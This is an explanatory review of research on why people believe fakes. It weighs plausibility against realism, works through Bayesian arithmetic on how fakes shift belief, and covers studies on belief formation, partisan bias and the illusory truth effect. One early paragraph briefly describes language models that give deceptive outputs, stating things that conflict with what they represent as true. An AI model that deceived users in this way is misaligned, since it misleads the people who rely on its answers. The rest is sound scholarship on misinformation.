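# Plausibility, realism and the damage done by synthetic deception

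## What does it mean to say that plausibility matters more than realism?

Synthetic deception is false belief that machine-generated media or text produces in people, whether a person planned the falsehood or the system generated it without being told to. Most public worry about it concerns realism, which is how closely a fake looks or sounds like a genuine recording, image, voice or document. A rival view is that plausibility matters more. Plausibility is how likely a claim seems to a person before they see the new evidence, given what they already know and believe.

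Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, tested plausibility separately from realism. They had a specialist make three synthetic videos of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, from the same real footage, with the same background and tone of voice, so that only her words differed. In the plausible video, she urged Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, much as she has in real life. In the two implausible videos, she attacked her own party or praised the opposing one. Of the viewers who saw the plausible video, 69.6% accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one.

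### Kinds of fake, kinds of belief

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. A cheapfake relies on ordinary editing, such as cutting, slowing or splicing. Decontextualised media are unaltered but presented with a misleading caption or context. For an experiment in Austria, reported in *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) made one of each from an interview about Christian values that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, gave to Vatican News. Every version supported the same false claim, that she mainly welcomes Christian refugees. For the decontextualised version, they added a misleading caption to the unaltered clip. For the cheapfake, they cut in audio from other interviews. For the deepfake, they had a voice imitator record an invented sentence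 and used an app to match von der Leyen's lips to it.

Credibility and misperception are also separate kinds of belief. A credibility rating is a person's judgment of whether a message is accurate, authentic or believable. A misperception is a false factual belief that the person holds after exposure to the message. People can form misperceptions even from messages they rate as not credible, as they did with the deepfake and the cheapfake of von der Leyen. An experiment that collects only credibility ratings can therefore miss some of the deception.

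A source cue is any sign of who is speaking or publishing that a person uses to judge a claim, such as a doctor's title or a newspaper's logo. Source cues are hard to assign to either plausibility or realism because they can affect both. In a fake of Pelosi praising Republicans, her face and voice help make the fake realistic, but they also identify her as the speaker, and the praise is implausible only because it comes from her.

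Realism applies more to some kinds of falsehood than to others. Fabricated media imitate genuine media. Deceptive text, whether or not it was written with a language model, may imitate a politician's style or a bank's letterhead, but a bare false claim has no original to imitate. Readers may also miss stylistic flaws in an imitation. The psychology news site PsyPost describes an experiment in which human speakers used phrases like "I think" more often than the machine-written imitations did, but this difference did not lower readers' ratings of the fake text's authenticity.

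A language model's own false statements are a separate case because no human deceiver need be involved. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, and the term does not imply that the model represents the statement as false. A deceptive output conflicts with what the model represents as true. In both cases the answer did come from the system and nobody forged it, so realism in the sense used for video hardly applies. The user has to go by the answer's plausibility, its wording and whatever trust the system has earned.

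### Where the fear of realism came from

The psychological case for worrying about realism rests on what Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, called the realism heuristic, by which people trust audiovisual material because it resembles the world. In Sundar's model, a feature of a medium supplies a cue, and the cue triggers a rule of thumb stored in memory, which people use to judge credibility quickly. Text leaves more room for error and deceit than video, because a writer has to put what they saw into words and a reader has to decode them, while video seems to need little decoding.

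Sundar offered this as a prediction and immediately reported contrary evidence. In several studies, college-age participants had rated text, alone or with pictures, more positively than audio or video. Sundar's explanation was that the material was news or educational content, and that readers carried over an old respect for newspapers. The heuristic also concerns the choice of medium, video or text, so a person could accept it and still doubt that a polished fake video persuades better than a rough one.

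Early writers on deepfakes took that further step. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) used the term for "hyper-realistic digital falsification" and expected fakes to grow steadily more convincing and harder to debunk. Their technical reason was the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces samples and a second judges how well they mimic the real thing, so that the first improves with every round. They imagined a fake recording of a candidate on the eve of an election, or of American officials admitting to a plot overseas.

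Yet their article opens with a crude fake. In the original image, Emma González, a student who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tears up a paper target. Someone altered it to show the student tearing up the US Constitution. Chesney and Citron call the fakes poor in quality but report that many people believed them. They add, in brackets, that an audience inclined to believe the message might disregard the red flags.

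In May 2019 a slowed-down video that made Pelosi seem drunk or unwell passed 2 million views on Facebook, according to C4ISRNET's *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but 'dumbfakes' may be worse* (2019). Within a week, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic's *About That Pelosi Video* (2019) warned against thinking that only a deepfake could seriously harm democracy, and observed that people are especially likely to believe such fakes when they confirm existing beliefs. Two of these three scholars had earlier raised the alarm about realism, and here they published the rival view as well.

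In September 2019, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, 2019) traced decades of audiovisual manipulation and concluded that successful deception had never required advanced technology. Manipulators can use lookalikes or present footage of one event as footage of another. In rural India, they misidentified a video to support false stories of child kidnapping, and violence followed. Forensic analysis is little help against mislabelled footage, because such footage has "no pixels out of order". *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) later made the related argument that the history of doctored photographs supplies precedents for deepfakes and that social norms help make recordings trustworthy.

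Cheapfakes are good evidence that deception doesn't need machine learning, but much weaker evidence that realism doesn't matter. Real footage with a false caption is still fully realistic, and the slowed Pelosi clip kept her actual face, the actual room and a distorted version of her actual voice. These fakes lack technical sophistication rather than realism. Their number doesn't settle much either. Weikmann and colleagues conclude from several content analyses that simple forgeries outnumber deepfakes online, but simple forgeries have also been easier to make, and a count of fakes in circulation doesn't measure how persuasive each one is.

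### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that plausibility outweighs realism has no single author, and people who hold it don't all hold the same thing.

The strongest version of the claim is that once a clip passes as a recording at all, making it more realistic adds nothing. The media commentator Kennedy comes close to this in *Remember that ‘drunk Pelosi’ video?*, asking who needs deepfakes when slowing a video to 75% of its speed will fool an audience that wants to believe it. Its headline, however, treats AI fakes as a growing danger. The commentary *Misinformation reloaded?* argues more cautiously that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-made misinformation are overblown, which leaves room for quality to matter somewhat.

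An experiment could refute the threshold claim by keeping a fake's words fixed, making it more realistic, and finding that more people accept it. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found with 2,085 participants that fake scandal videos damaged reputations and text-only fakes did not. This supports the realism heuristic. It is less direct evidence on the threshold claim, because Dan compared video with text, and a supporter of the claim could argue that text never reached the threshold.

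A more moderate claim, and probably the one most people have in mind, is that plausibility affects acceptance more than realism does. But the two have no common unit, so we can't say how bad the lip-syncing must be to equal a politician praising a hated rival. An experimenter who pairs an outrageous script with a slight blur will find that plausibility matters more, while one who pairs a mildly odd script with a melting face will find that realism does. The comparison is meaningful only for the range of fakes that people actually encounter, which changes as the tools improve. If nearly every fake looks realistic, differences in realism will explain little of the difference in what people believe, even if realism is the reason anyone believes the fakes at all.

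Plausibility and realism may also interact. Implausible words can make viewers look for flaws in the picture, and a convincing picture can make people believe a claim they would have dismissed in print. Hameleers and colleagues expected something like the first effect, on the theory that people accept what they see and hear until something makes them suspicious. Viewers of their implausible videos did complain far more often that the video looked artificial, although all of the videos came from the same footage. If the two do interact this way, how real a fake looks depends partly on what is said in it, and there is no general answer to whether plausibility or realism matters more.

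### What counts as damage

Whether a fake does damage depends only partly on whether viewers accept it. The Pelosi video that most viewers accepted was a call for the parties to get along, which would have hurt nobody.

The harm a fake does through belief depends on how many people encounter it, how many of them believe it, what they then do, and how long a correction takes to reach them. Very roughly, these factors multiply, so a fake that almost nobody sees does little harm however good it is. Exposure often depends more on the press and the platforms than on the fake itself. Chesney and colleagues report that Twitter's co-founder Biz Stone said only 300 people on Twitter had watched the doctored Pelosi video before news outlets began covering it.

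Plausibility might even reduce the number of people who see a fake. Chesney and Citron cite a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter, which found that users were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods than accurate news. The researchers suspected that novelty was the reason. A claim that fits everything its audience already thinks is not very novel, so the fakes that spread furthest may not be the ones people accept most readily.

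People also differ in how they act on a deception. One employee who follows a forged instruction can cost a company more than a large audience that laughs at a clip and does nothing further.

The time it takes to correct a fake matters most at what Chesney and Citron call decisional chokepoints, short windows in which people make decisions they can't take back. Besides elections, they give the example of a professional sports draft. A compromising fake video of a top prospect appears just as the draft begins, cautious teams pick someone else, and the player may lose millions of dollars even if everyone later doubts the video. Realism can do damage here that acceptance rates don't capture, because a better fake may take longer to expose. But quick exposure doesn't always stop people from sharing a fake. The *Washington Post* had warned about the edited Pelosi videos hours before Donald Trump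 and Rudy Giuliani each shared one.

Some harms do not depend on anyone believing a fake. A fake sex video can humiliate and frighten the person it depicts even when viewers know it is fake. A politician can also dismiss genuine footage as a deepfake, and *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that this tactic may succeed.

### Measuring the two separately

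In *The Psychology of Deception*, Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026) describe a questionnaire they built to test whether viewers distinguish the message from its delivery. They began with 419 candidate statements drawn from older scales, the remarks of 26 people who watched real and fake videos, and a machine-learning tool that generates test items. They cut these to 123, and then to 31 using ratings from 13 experts. They gave English, Italian and Slovene versions to 733 people and used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together. The statements formed two groups of eleven.

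One group of eleven statements measures trust in content, for example that the information seemed plausible or was consistent with what the viewer already knew. The other eleven measure trust in presentation, and describe flaws such as mouth movements that do not match the sound, an unnatural voice or a blurry face. Viewers rate their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale, and each group's score is the average of its ratings, after reversing those for negative statements. A deepfake of a politician voicing their usual views with badly matched lips could score high on content and low on presentation.

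Conservatism and trust in the media were associated with higher trust in content, and media literacy and a habit of reflection with lower trust in content. None of the four was associated with trust in presentation. Trust in content was the strongest predictor of whether people intended to like, share or recommend a video, while trust in presentation did not significantly predict it. In a separate experiment with 1,124 people, trust in content predicted how far attitudes shifted on both climate change and immigration, while trust in presentation predicted the shift only on immigration. These are correlations, and viewers who were ready to be persuaded may have rated the message more favourably. The researchers also varied the actual quality of the videos, changing content and presentation together, but this did not change the videos' effect on attitudes.

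The content score may not measure plausibility alone. Five of its eleven statements are about whether the source is verified, well known, credible or reputable, or whether the video matches what the source has published before. All eleven presentation statements also describe faults, while ten of the eleven content statements describe merits, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read could push the answers into two groups for that reason alone. The two scores have different correlates, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation but doesn't rule that out. Viewers also fill in the questionnaire after watching, so the video may already have influenced their answers. To measure plausibility by itself, a researcher would have to ask people how likely the claim is before they see the fake, or ask a comparable group who never see it.

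## How does what people already believe decide whether they accept a false claim?

People who already think a claim is probably true need less evidence to accept it than people who think it absurd. A perfectly rational person would do the same, though critics often call it a bias. Psychologists disagree about how closely real people resemble that rational person, including in the first second of reading. Some hold that people believe a sentence as soon as they understand it, while others hold that people check it against what they know as they read.

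### What a rational viewer would do

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 0.5. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × L

The prior odds are the viewer's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Plausibility sets the prior odds, and realism raises L. A video in which a politician's lips drift out of sync with the words could easily turn up whether or not the politician said them, so L is close to 1. A video with no visible fault is harder to explain if the politician never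 said the words, so L is higher.

L also depends on what the viewer knows about fakes. Suppose that if a politician made a certain remark, there is an 80% chance that a clean recording reaches the viewer, and that if the politician didn't, there is a 4% chance that someone forges one just as good. L is then 20. If cheap tools raise the 4% to 40%, L falls to 2, even though the clip itself hasn't changed. A viewer who hasn't heard about the tools will still use 20, while one who has will give less weight to genuine recordings too, since they look the same as forgeries.

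The table takes L = 2 for a crude fake and L = 20 for a polished one.

| Belief before the fake | After a crude fake (L = 2) | After a polished fake (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 99% |

In the middle row, the prior odds are 0.5. The crude fake doubles them to 1, a probability of 50%, and the polished fake raises them to 10, a probability of 10/11, or 91%. The extra polish therefore adds 41 percentage points for this viewer, but fewer than five for the viewer who was already nearly convinced and fewer than two for the viewer who thought the claim absurd.

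Experiments have no common unit for plausibility and realism, but this model does, because both multiply the odds. Raising the prior from 0.001 to 1/3 multiplies the odds by about 500, while replacing the crude fake with the polished one multiplies them by 10. Plausibility's larger effect here comes from the choice of numbers. If the priors ranged only from 0.2 to 1/3 and the fakes from worthless (L = 1) to polished, plausibility would account for a factor of 2 and realism for a factor of 20.

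The model also gives the prior at which a fake changes belief the most. If p is the prior probability, the probability afterwards is Lp / (1 + (L − 1)p), and the shift in belief is that figure minus p. The shift peaks where its slope with respect to p is zero, which happens when 1 + (L − 1)p = √L. Solving for p gives:

p = 1 / (1 + √L)

The crude fake shifts belief most at a prior of about 0.41, where it raises a viewer's belief from 41% to 59%. The polished fake does so at about 0.18, raising belief from 18% to 82%. A lie that everyone already believes changes little, because there is little doubt left to remove. As realism improves, the peak moves towards less plausible claims, and at L = 100 it lies at about 0.09. Better realism thus makes less plausible lies more dangerous, so even if plausibility matters more than realism for today's fakes, that may not hold for better ones.

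This example is only an illustration, since the values of L are invented and the formula assumes a consistent reasoner, which few people are. The size of the shift in belief is also a poor guide to damage when people act only above a certain level of confidence. An accountant who starts out 90% sure and pays an invoice only when at least 98% sure would refuse after the crude fake but pay after the polished one, even though polish adds little confidence at that starting point.

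Psychologists who study reading sometimes use "plausibility" to mean something other than probability. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* cites one definition based on how likely a situation is and another based on how well a scenario fits prior knowledge. An extra detail may make a story fit prior knowledge better, but it also makes the story less probable, because it is one more thing that could be false.

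### Does understanding begin with belief?

To follow Bayes' rule, people must be able to consider a claim before deciding how far to believe it. René Descartes thought they could. Baruch Spinoza thought people accept an idea in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that comes later, if at all. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested the two views against each other in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*.

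They compare the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so an untagged book is plainly unread. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves work, but a newly arrived novel looks like nonfiction until someone reads it. If both librarians finish the job, their shelves are equally reliable. If someone interrupts them, only the Spinozan librarian will mistake fiction for nonfiction, and that librarian will never mistake nonfiction for fiction.

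In the main experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas believed they were learning words of the Hopi language. They read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the first noun was a nonsense word, and on most trials they then saw the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded just after this word, and the student had to press a button quickly. In a later test, students correctly identified 55% of both the true and the false statements when they had not been interrupted. When they had been interrupted, they correctly identified 58% of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones.

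When students mislabelled statements they had never seen, they called more of them false (8%) than true (3%), so they were not simply guessing "true" whenever they felt unsure. But the experiment was small. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the drop from 55% to 35% is based on about 70 answers.

In a later experiment, reported in *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) asked people to recommend prison terms after reading crime reports in which the colour of the ink marked some statements as false. Some readers also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. These distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the statements made it look worse. Readers without this second task recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

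Among philosophers, Mandelbaum (2014) takes the Spinozan view furthest, arguing that what people already believe does not at first affect whether they form a new belief, and that they generally believe what others say even when they know it to be false. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* defends a similar position, arguing in part that people later reason from information they accepted while distracted. If this is right, a claim's plausibility cannot affect whether someone first accepts it, only whether they later reject it, which takes attention. Somebody scrolling through a news feed while talking to a friend would believe the outlandish lies as well as the ordinary ones.

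### Checking against what one knows

Gilbert and colleagues used nonsense words such as "twyrin" because they wanted students to rely on the verdict rather than on prior knowledge. This also removed plausibility from the experiment, so the result can't show what happens when a claim conflicts with something the reader knows.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, brought prior knowledge back into this kind of experiment. They first had 12 students rate 288 simple statements. They then selected some that the students judged with confidence, such as "Perfume contains scents" and "Soft soap is edible", and others that split the students evenly, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" and "Tooth paste contains sulfur". Another 36 students studied a selection of these statements along with verdicts on whether they were true, and a tone interrupted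 half of the trials, as in the Hopi experiment.

When people had only weak beliefs about a false statement, interruption cut their later accuracy from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert would expect. Accuracy fell from 83% to 79% for false statements that contradicted firm beliefs. This smaller drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so distraction may slightly reduce accuracy even when people have firm knowledge.

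Students might also have answered the later test from general knowledge, without checking anything during the first reading. Richter and colleagues guarded against this by adding statements that the students hadn't studied and by varying the time allowed for an answer. Shorter time limits reduced accuracy for all statements, but least for studied statements on familiar matters, which suggests that the students did some of the checking during the first reading. In a second experiment, 38 students read only familiar statements, without verdicts. Some tried to remember whether each statement was true, and the rest tried only to memorise it. Their goal made no reliable difference, and accuracy was 82% with or without distraction, compared with 73% for statements they hadn't studied.

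More direct evidence comes from a task in which truth is irrelevant. In the classic Stroop test, people are slow to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour, because they can't help reading it. Richter and colleagues built a version of this test for truth. Thirty-two students saw sentences one word at a time and had to say whether the last word was correctly spelled. When it was, they took 893 milliseconds to answer "yes" if the word made the sentence false and 744 if it made the sentence true. In a faster-paced experiment, participants also took longer to answer "no" than "yes" when the sentence was true. They had apparently judged whether the sentences were true without being asked to.

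To rule out the possibility that the words in the false sentences were simply less related to each other, the researchers compared the true and false sentences on a statistical measure of how often words occur in similar texts, and found no difference. Isberner and Richter later simplified the task further by asking only what colour the word was. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) reports that people in that study still took 31 milliseconds longer to answer "yes" after implausible sentences.

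Readers even check assumptions that a text leaves unstated. Richter and colleagues describe work by Singer in which people read that someone poured water on a bonfire and the fire grew hotter. Afterwards, they were quicker than other readers to answer whether water extinguishes fire, as if the odd sequence had already brought the fact to mind.

These response times cannot refute Spinoza outright, because a reader might accept a false sentence for a tenth of a second and then reject it, and the delay would look the same. Richter and colleagues accept this, and conclude that their results limit the scope of Gilbert's model without falsifying it. They expect the model to hold where people have little relevant knowledge, such as when patients read medical information or people read about events they did not witness.

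Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, found a different weakness in the nonsense-word design. A student who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still has almost no idea what a twyrin is, so there is little to remember. Learning that someone does not own a television, however, suggests what that person is like. When statements were informative when false, interruption no longer damaged people's memory that the statements were false.

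Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, reran the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible statements about the real world. With plausible statements, people mistook false for true more often than true for false, as Gilbert had found. With implausible statements, the bias reversed. The result deserves limited weight because it appeared in a short conference abstract that gives no figures, but it fits Bayes' rule well. Someone who only half remembers whether a statement was labelled true or false has weak evidence, so their prior belief largely decides their answer.

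*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) supports Gilbert. It tested whether people who merely come across a false statement go on to believe what follows from it. In one example, people read that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Later they judged whether the space shuttle Columbia had disintegrated over Texas in 2003, which is true but conflicts with the first statement. Ratings of the Columbia statement fell, whereas they should have risen if the earlier reading had only made the topic feel familiar.

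Mikell and Powell found this pattern in three experiments whose plans they had registered before collecting data. People knew throughout that the statements might be false, and in the third experiment the instructions reminded them every time. The effects were small. In the first experiment, the effect was very roughly half as large as among people who had been misled into thinking the statements were facts. In the third, a simpler analysis that counted only whether people answered "true" or "false" left open whether there was any effect.

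The statements in these experiments were about fairly obscure points of history. In the first experiment, people leaned towards "true" in 72% of their initial answers, although only half of the statements were true, so many of the falsehoods must have sounded right to them. Richter and colleagues also found that people were vulnerable when their knowledge was thin, so the two sets of results are compatible, even though the researchers favour different theories. Firm knowledge protects people against a false claim, but a vague sense that it sounds odd may not. On an unfamiliar subject, people may therefore accept a false claim that doesn't match their expectations, as long as they know nothing against it.

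### Default trust and vigilance

Two broader theories concern how people deal with others, who may have reasons to lie. The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people passively believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* explains that this default exists because it makes cooperation and communication efficient. Checking every remark would be a greater burden than occasionally being deceived.

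In Levine's truth-default theory, listeners weigh the evidence only after something arouses their suspicion, such as an implausible claim, a visible motive to lie, a shifty manner or a warning from someone else. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, every change in plausibility or realism moves belief at least slightly. Levine's theory therefore supports the strong claim that realism stops mattering once a clip passes as a recording, because viewers don't scrutinize a plausible clip with no glaring fault. It also implies that the standard for passing depends on the message, because viewers inspect a clip more closely when its content seems wrong.

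*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Sperber, Mercier and colleagues, describes people as less trusting. It argues from evolution that communication lasts only if listeners benefit from it on average, and that listeners who believed everything would attract so many liars that they would do better to stop listening. So people must have ways of checking both the speaker and the claim. They check a claim by comparing it with what they already believe. If the two conflict, they reject the claim unless the speaker is trustworthy enough, or the argument good enough, to justify a change of mind. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier adds that people whose more sophisticated checks fail tend to become stubborn rather than gullible.

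All the theories predict that people will usually accept a plausible lie, but they differ over implausible ones. The Spinozan view predicts that a tired or distracted reader will end up believing an implausible claim, while Mercier would expect that reader to dismiss it. Levine's theory allows for either outcome, depending on whether the reader notices enough to become suspicious. The reversal that Vorms and colleagues found favours Mercier's view, and how quickly people in the spelling task reacted to obvious falsehoods also favours it, though less directly.

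Some evidence also suggests that suspicion works faster than Levine's theory requires. Richter and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul and others in which people first learned to associate certain faces with false messages. After glimpsing one of these faces, they classified a word faster when it followed a word with the opposite meaning, such as "full" after "hollow", than when it followed a word with a similar meaning. The second word appeared a tenth of a second after the first, too soon for deliberate doubt. Distrust seems to make people think of the opposite of what they have just read.

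Checking a claim for conflict with existing beliefs won't catch falsehoods that agree with those beliefs, and it will also block surprising truths. How well this check serves people depends on how accurate their beliefs already were.

### Expecting a claim and wanting it

Supporters of a political party tend to expect the worst of its opponents, and they may also enjoy believing it. They could accept a fake about an opponent because it fits what they expect, or because they want it to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

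In Bayes' rule, expectations belong in the prior, so two honest people with different priors can watch the same clip and reasonably come to opposite conclusions. Wishful thinking instead distorts L, the strength of the evidence, so that a person treats the same recording as strong evidence when it is welcome and weak evidence when it isn't. The two are easiest to tell apart when hope and expectation conflict. A Republican might be delighted by a clip of Nancy Pelosi attacking her own party and still not believe it. A Democrat who has long suspected a favourite senator of taking bribes might be dismayed by a clip that seems to confirm it, but believe it.

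Abendroth and Richter measured how strongly people's positions affect their judgment of facts, though they did not separate hope from expectation in this way. In their first two experiments, people first said which side they took on 14 disputed topics, including biofuels, cannabis and vegan diets for children, and then judged 56 claims about them. Half of the claims were true, and both true and false claims supported each side of each dispute. A later experiment used 40 claims on ten of the topics. The table gives the share of claims people accepted as true.

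| Experiment | False, own side | False, other side | True, own side | True, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 students | 56% | 37% | 86% | 58% |
| 50 online participants | 60% | 29% | 86% | 59% |
| 226 online participants | 47% | 31% | 80% | 62% |

People were clearly more willing to accept falsehoods that suited their position, but they still distinguished true claims from false ones. The odds of accepting a claim were four to five times higher if it was true when it favored a person's own side, and two to four times higher when it favored the other side. So people were at least as good at telling facts from falsehoods on their own side, but they started from a higher level of acceptance. A difference in priors would produce this pattern.

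Response times support the idea that belief and knowledge conflict. People took longer to correctly reject falsehoods that suited them and to correctly accept truths that did not. They may have known the answer but had to overcome a first impression. Some may instead have been thinking up objections to unwelcome facts, as motivated reasoners do.

To isolate the first impression, Abendroth and Richter used the colour task, in which nobody judges whether a claim is true. When a claim went against people's position, they were slower to answer "yes" if it was false than if it was true. When it agreed with their position, its truth made no reliable difference. This pattern appeared in both the experiment with 84 people and the one with 226. The researchers argue that beliefs therefore bias comprehension itself, before motivated reasoning can begin.

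The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence from explicit judgments. The effects were tiny, and the key statistical tests only narrowly passed the usual threshold. The researchers predicted that claims that went against people's position would slow their "yes" answers overall, but they found this only in the smaller experiment, not in the larger one. Quick reactions may also involve feeling, since an unwelcome claim might annoy people as quickly as it makes them doubt it.

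Abendroth and Richter also checked whether people accepted false claims because they lacked the facts. Before the larger experiment, participants answered a question about the fact behind each claim, such as what children need calcium for, and got about 75% right. Many of them therefore knew enough to reject the false claims but still accepted a good number. The researchers accounted for this knowledge in their analysis, but did not test whether belief had less influence on participants who knew the relevant fact.

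Opinions can have the same involuntary effect as facts. In an experiment by Gilead and colleagues, which Abendroth and Richter describe, people only had to say whether sentences were grammatical. According to some sentences, the internet had made people more isolated; according to others, it had made them more sociable. Participants were faster to judge a sentence grammatical when they agreed with it.

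### Do plausibility and realism act separately?

Bayes' rule, as set out above, multiplies two independent numbers, so it assumes that viewers judge how likely a claim was separately from how good the recording is. The complaints that the implausible Pelosi videos looked artificial suggest that real viewers don't keep these judgments separate.

Part of that reaction is reasonable. A smear around the mouth might come from forgery or from poor compression, and the less likely the words are, the more likely forgery is. But viewers make a mistake if they then treat the artificial look as a further reason to disbelieve the words. They noticed the smear only because the words were implausible, so they are counting the implausibility twice.

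The error can be large. Suppose two equally polished fakes present different claims, one plausible with a prior of 1/3 and one less plausible with a prior of 0.1. With L = 20 for each, viewers should end up at 91% and 69%, a gap of 22 points due to the priors alone. If the odd content leads viewers to treat the second clip as a crude fake, with L = 2, they end up at 18% for that claim and the gap grows to 73 points. An experimenter might attribute the whole gap to plausibility, even though the extra 51 points depend on how real the clip seemed.

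Realism may also affect how plausible a claim seems. Abendroth and Richter cite a study by Schroeder and others in which readers found information more plausible once it had become part of their mental picture of the situation in a text, whether or not it was objectively plausible. A convincing video gives viewers such a picture directly. If this has the same effect, a realistic fake would make its claim seem more plausible in itself, as well as providing stronger evidence for it. The experiments on checking can't settle this because they used sentences on a screen, not recordings.

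Forgers create another link between the two, because a forger who knows what an audience suspects will produce a clip that confirms it. Clips that fit a popular suspicion are therefore more likely to be forgeries than clips of something nobody would think to invent, and a careful viewer would give them a lower L. For a claim with a prior of 1/3, reducing L from 20 to 5 would lower belief from 91% to 71%. If truth-default theory is correct, few viewers will make this correction, because a clip that agrees with what they already believe gives them no reason to wonder who made it.

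## Why do repetition and easy reading make false claims feel true?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even though rereading it gives them no new evidence and so, under Bayes' rule, should not change their odds. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Someone who wants to spread a falsehood can therefore make it more plausible just by repeating it, before showing anyone a fake.

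### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements and asked them to rate how confident they were that each was true or false. The researchers chose plausible statements that few students would know, on topics ranging from politics to sports and the arts. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give the examples "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because it is a rodent.

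The same people rated more statements two weeks later, and again two weeks after that. Some statements appeared in every session, mixed with others that appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, people read a set of statements while doing something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, which may come minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of a longer list, half of it repeated and half new. The effect is the average truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones. Experimenters rotate the lists so that each statement is repeated for some people and new to others. Otherwise, the repeated statements might have been more plausible to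 begin with.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimated the effect at a Hedges' g of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Hedges' g here is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 64% of new ones.

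That estimate already includes a downward correction. Small studies in this field report larger effects than big ones, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Ye and colleagues had to guess missing statistics for most of their 366 effect sizes, and other reasonable guesses gave averages between 0.35 and 0.44.

The effect of repetition on belief varies widely between set-ups. The variances in the meta-analysis imply that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect, so in some set-ups repetition probably does nothing or even lowers belief.

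### What happens at first exposure

Much of the variation depends on what people do and learn when they first see a statement. The table gives the averages Ye and colleagues found.

| At first exposure | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People only read or listened | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| People judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| Nothing indicated whether it was true | 0.43 |
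| Something indicated that it was true | 0.70 |
| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 |

These averages don't adjust for other differences between the studies, but when Ye and colleagues made that adjustment, judging truth and learning that a statement is false both still reduced the effect. Judging truth nearly removed it. The same thing happened with news in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*. People who first rated headlines for interest later found them more accurate than new headlines, but people who first rated them for truthfulness did not. This protection may fade after about two days, according to evidence that Ye and colleagues cite.

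How people learn that a statement is false also seems to matter. When experimenters told people after the exposure phase which statements were false, or gave them reason to think a source was unreliable, repetition made the statements less believable. Simple labels had no reliable effect. Each of these comparisons rests on few results, only five for labels. General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference either, perhaps because they don't tell people which ones.

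Repetition had about the same effect on true and false statements, and on spoken and written ones. Giving people less time to answer during the test made no difference. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary factual statements (0.41), possibly because researchers choose factual statements for being uncertain and headlines for being newsworthy.

### Ease as a sign of truth

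The most common explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy it feels to read, hear or understand something. A sentence is easier to understand the second time, and people take this ease as a sign that it is true. This inference can be reasonable, because if most of what people hear is true, a claim they have heard before is more likely to be true than one somebody has just made up.

Fluency also raises belief without any repetition, as expected. Hassan and Barber describe work from 1999 in which Reber and Schwarz found that people rated statements as truer when the print was easy to read. Lev-Ari and Keysar found the same for speech that was easy to understand. Clear sound and undistorted pictures are also easy to process, so realism may raise plausibility through fluency. A language model's smooth prose may do the same.

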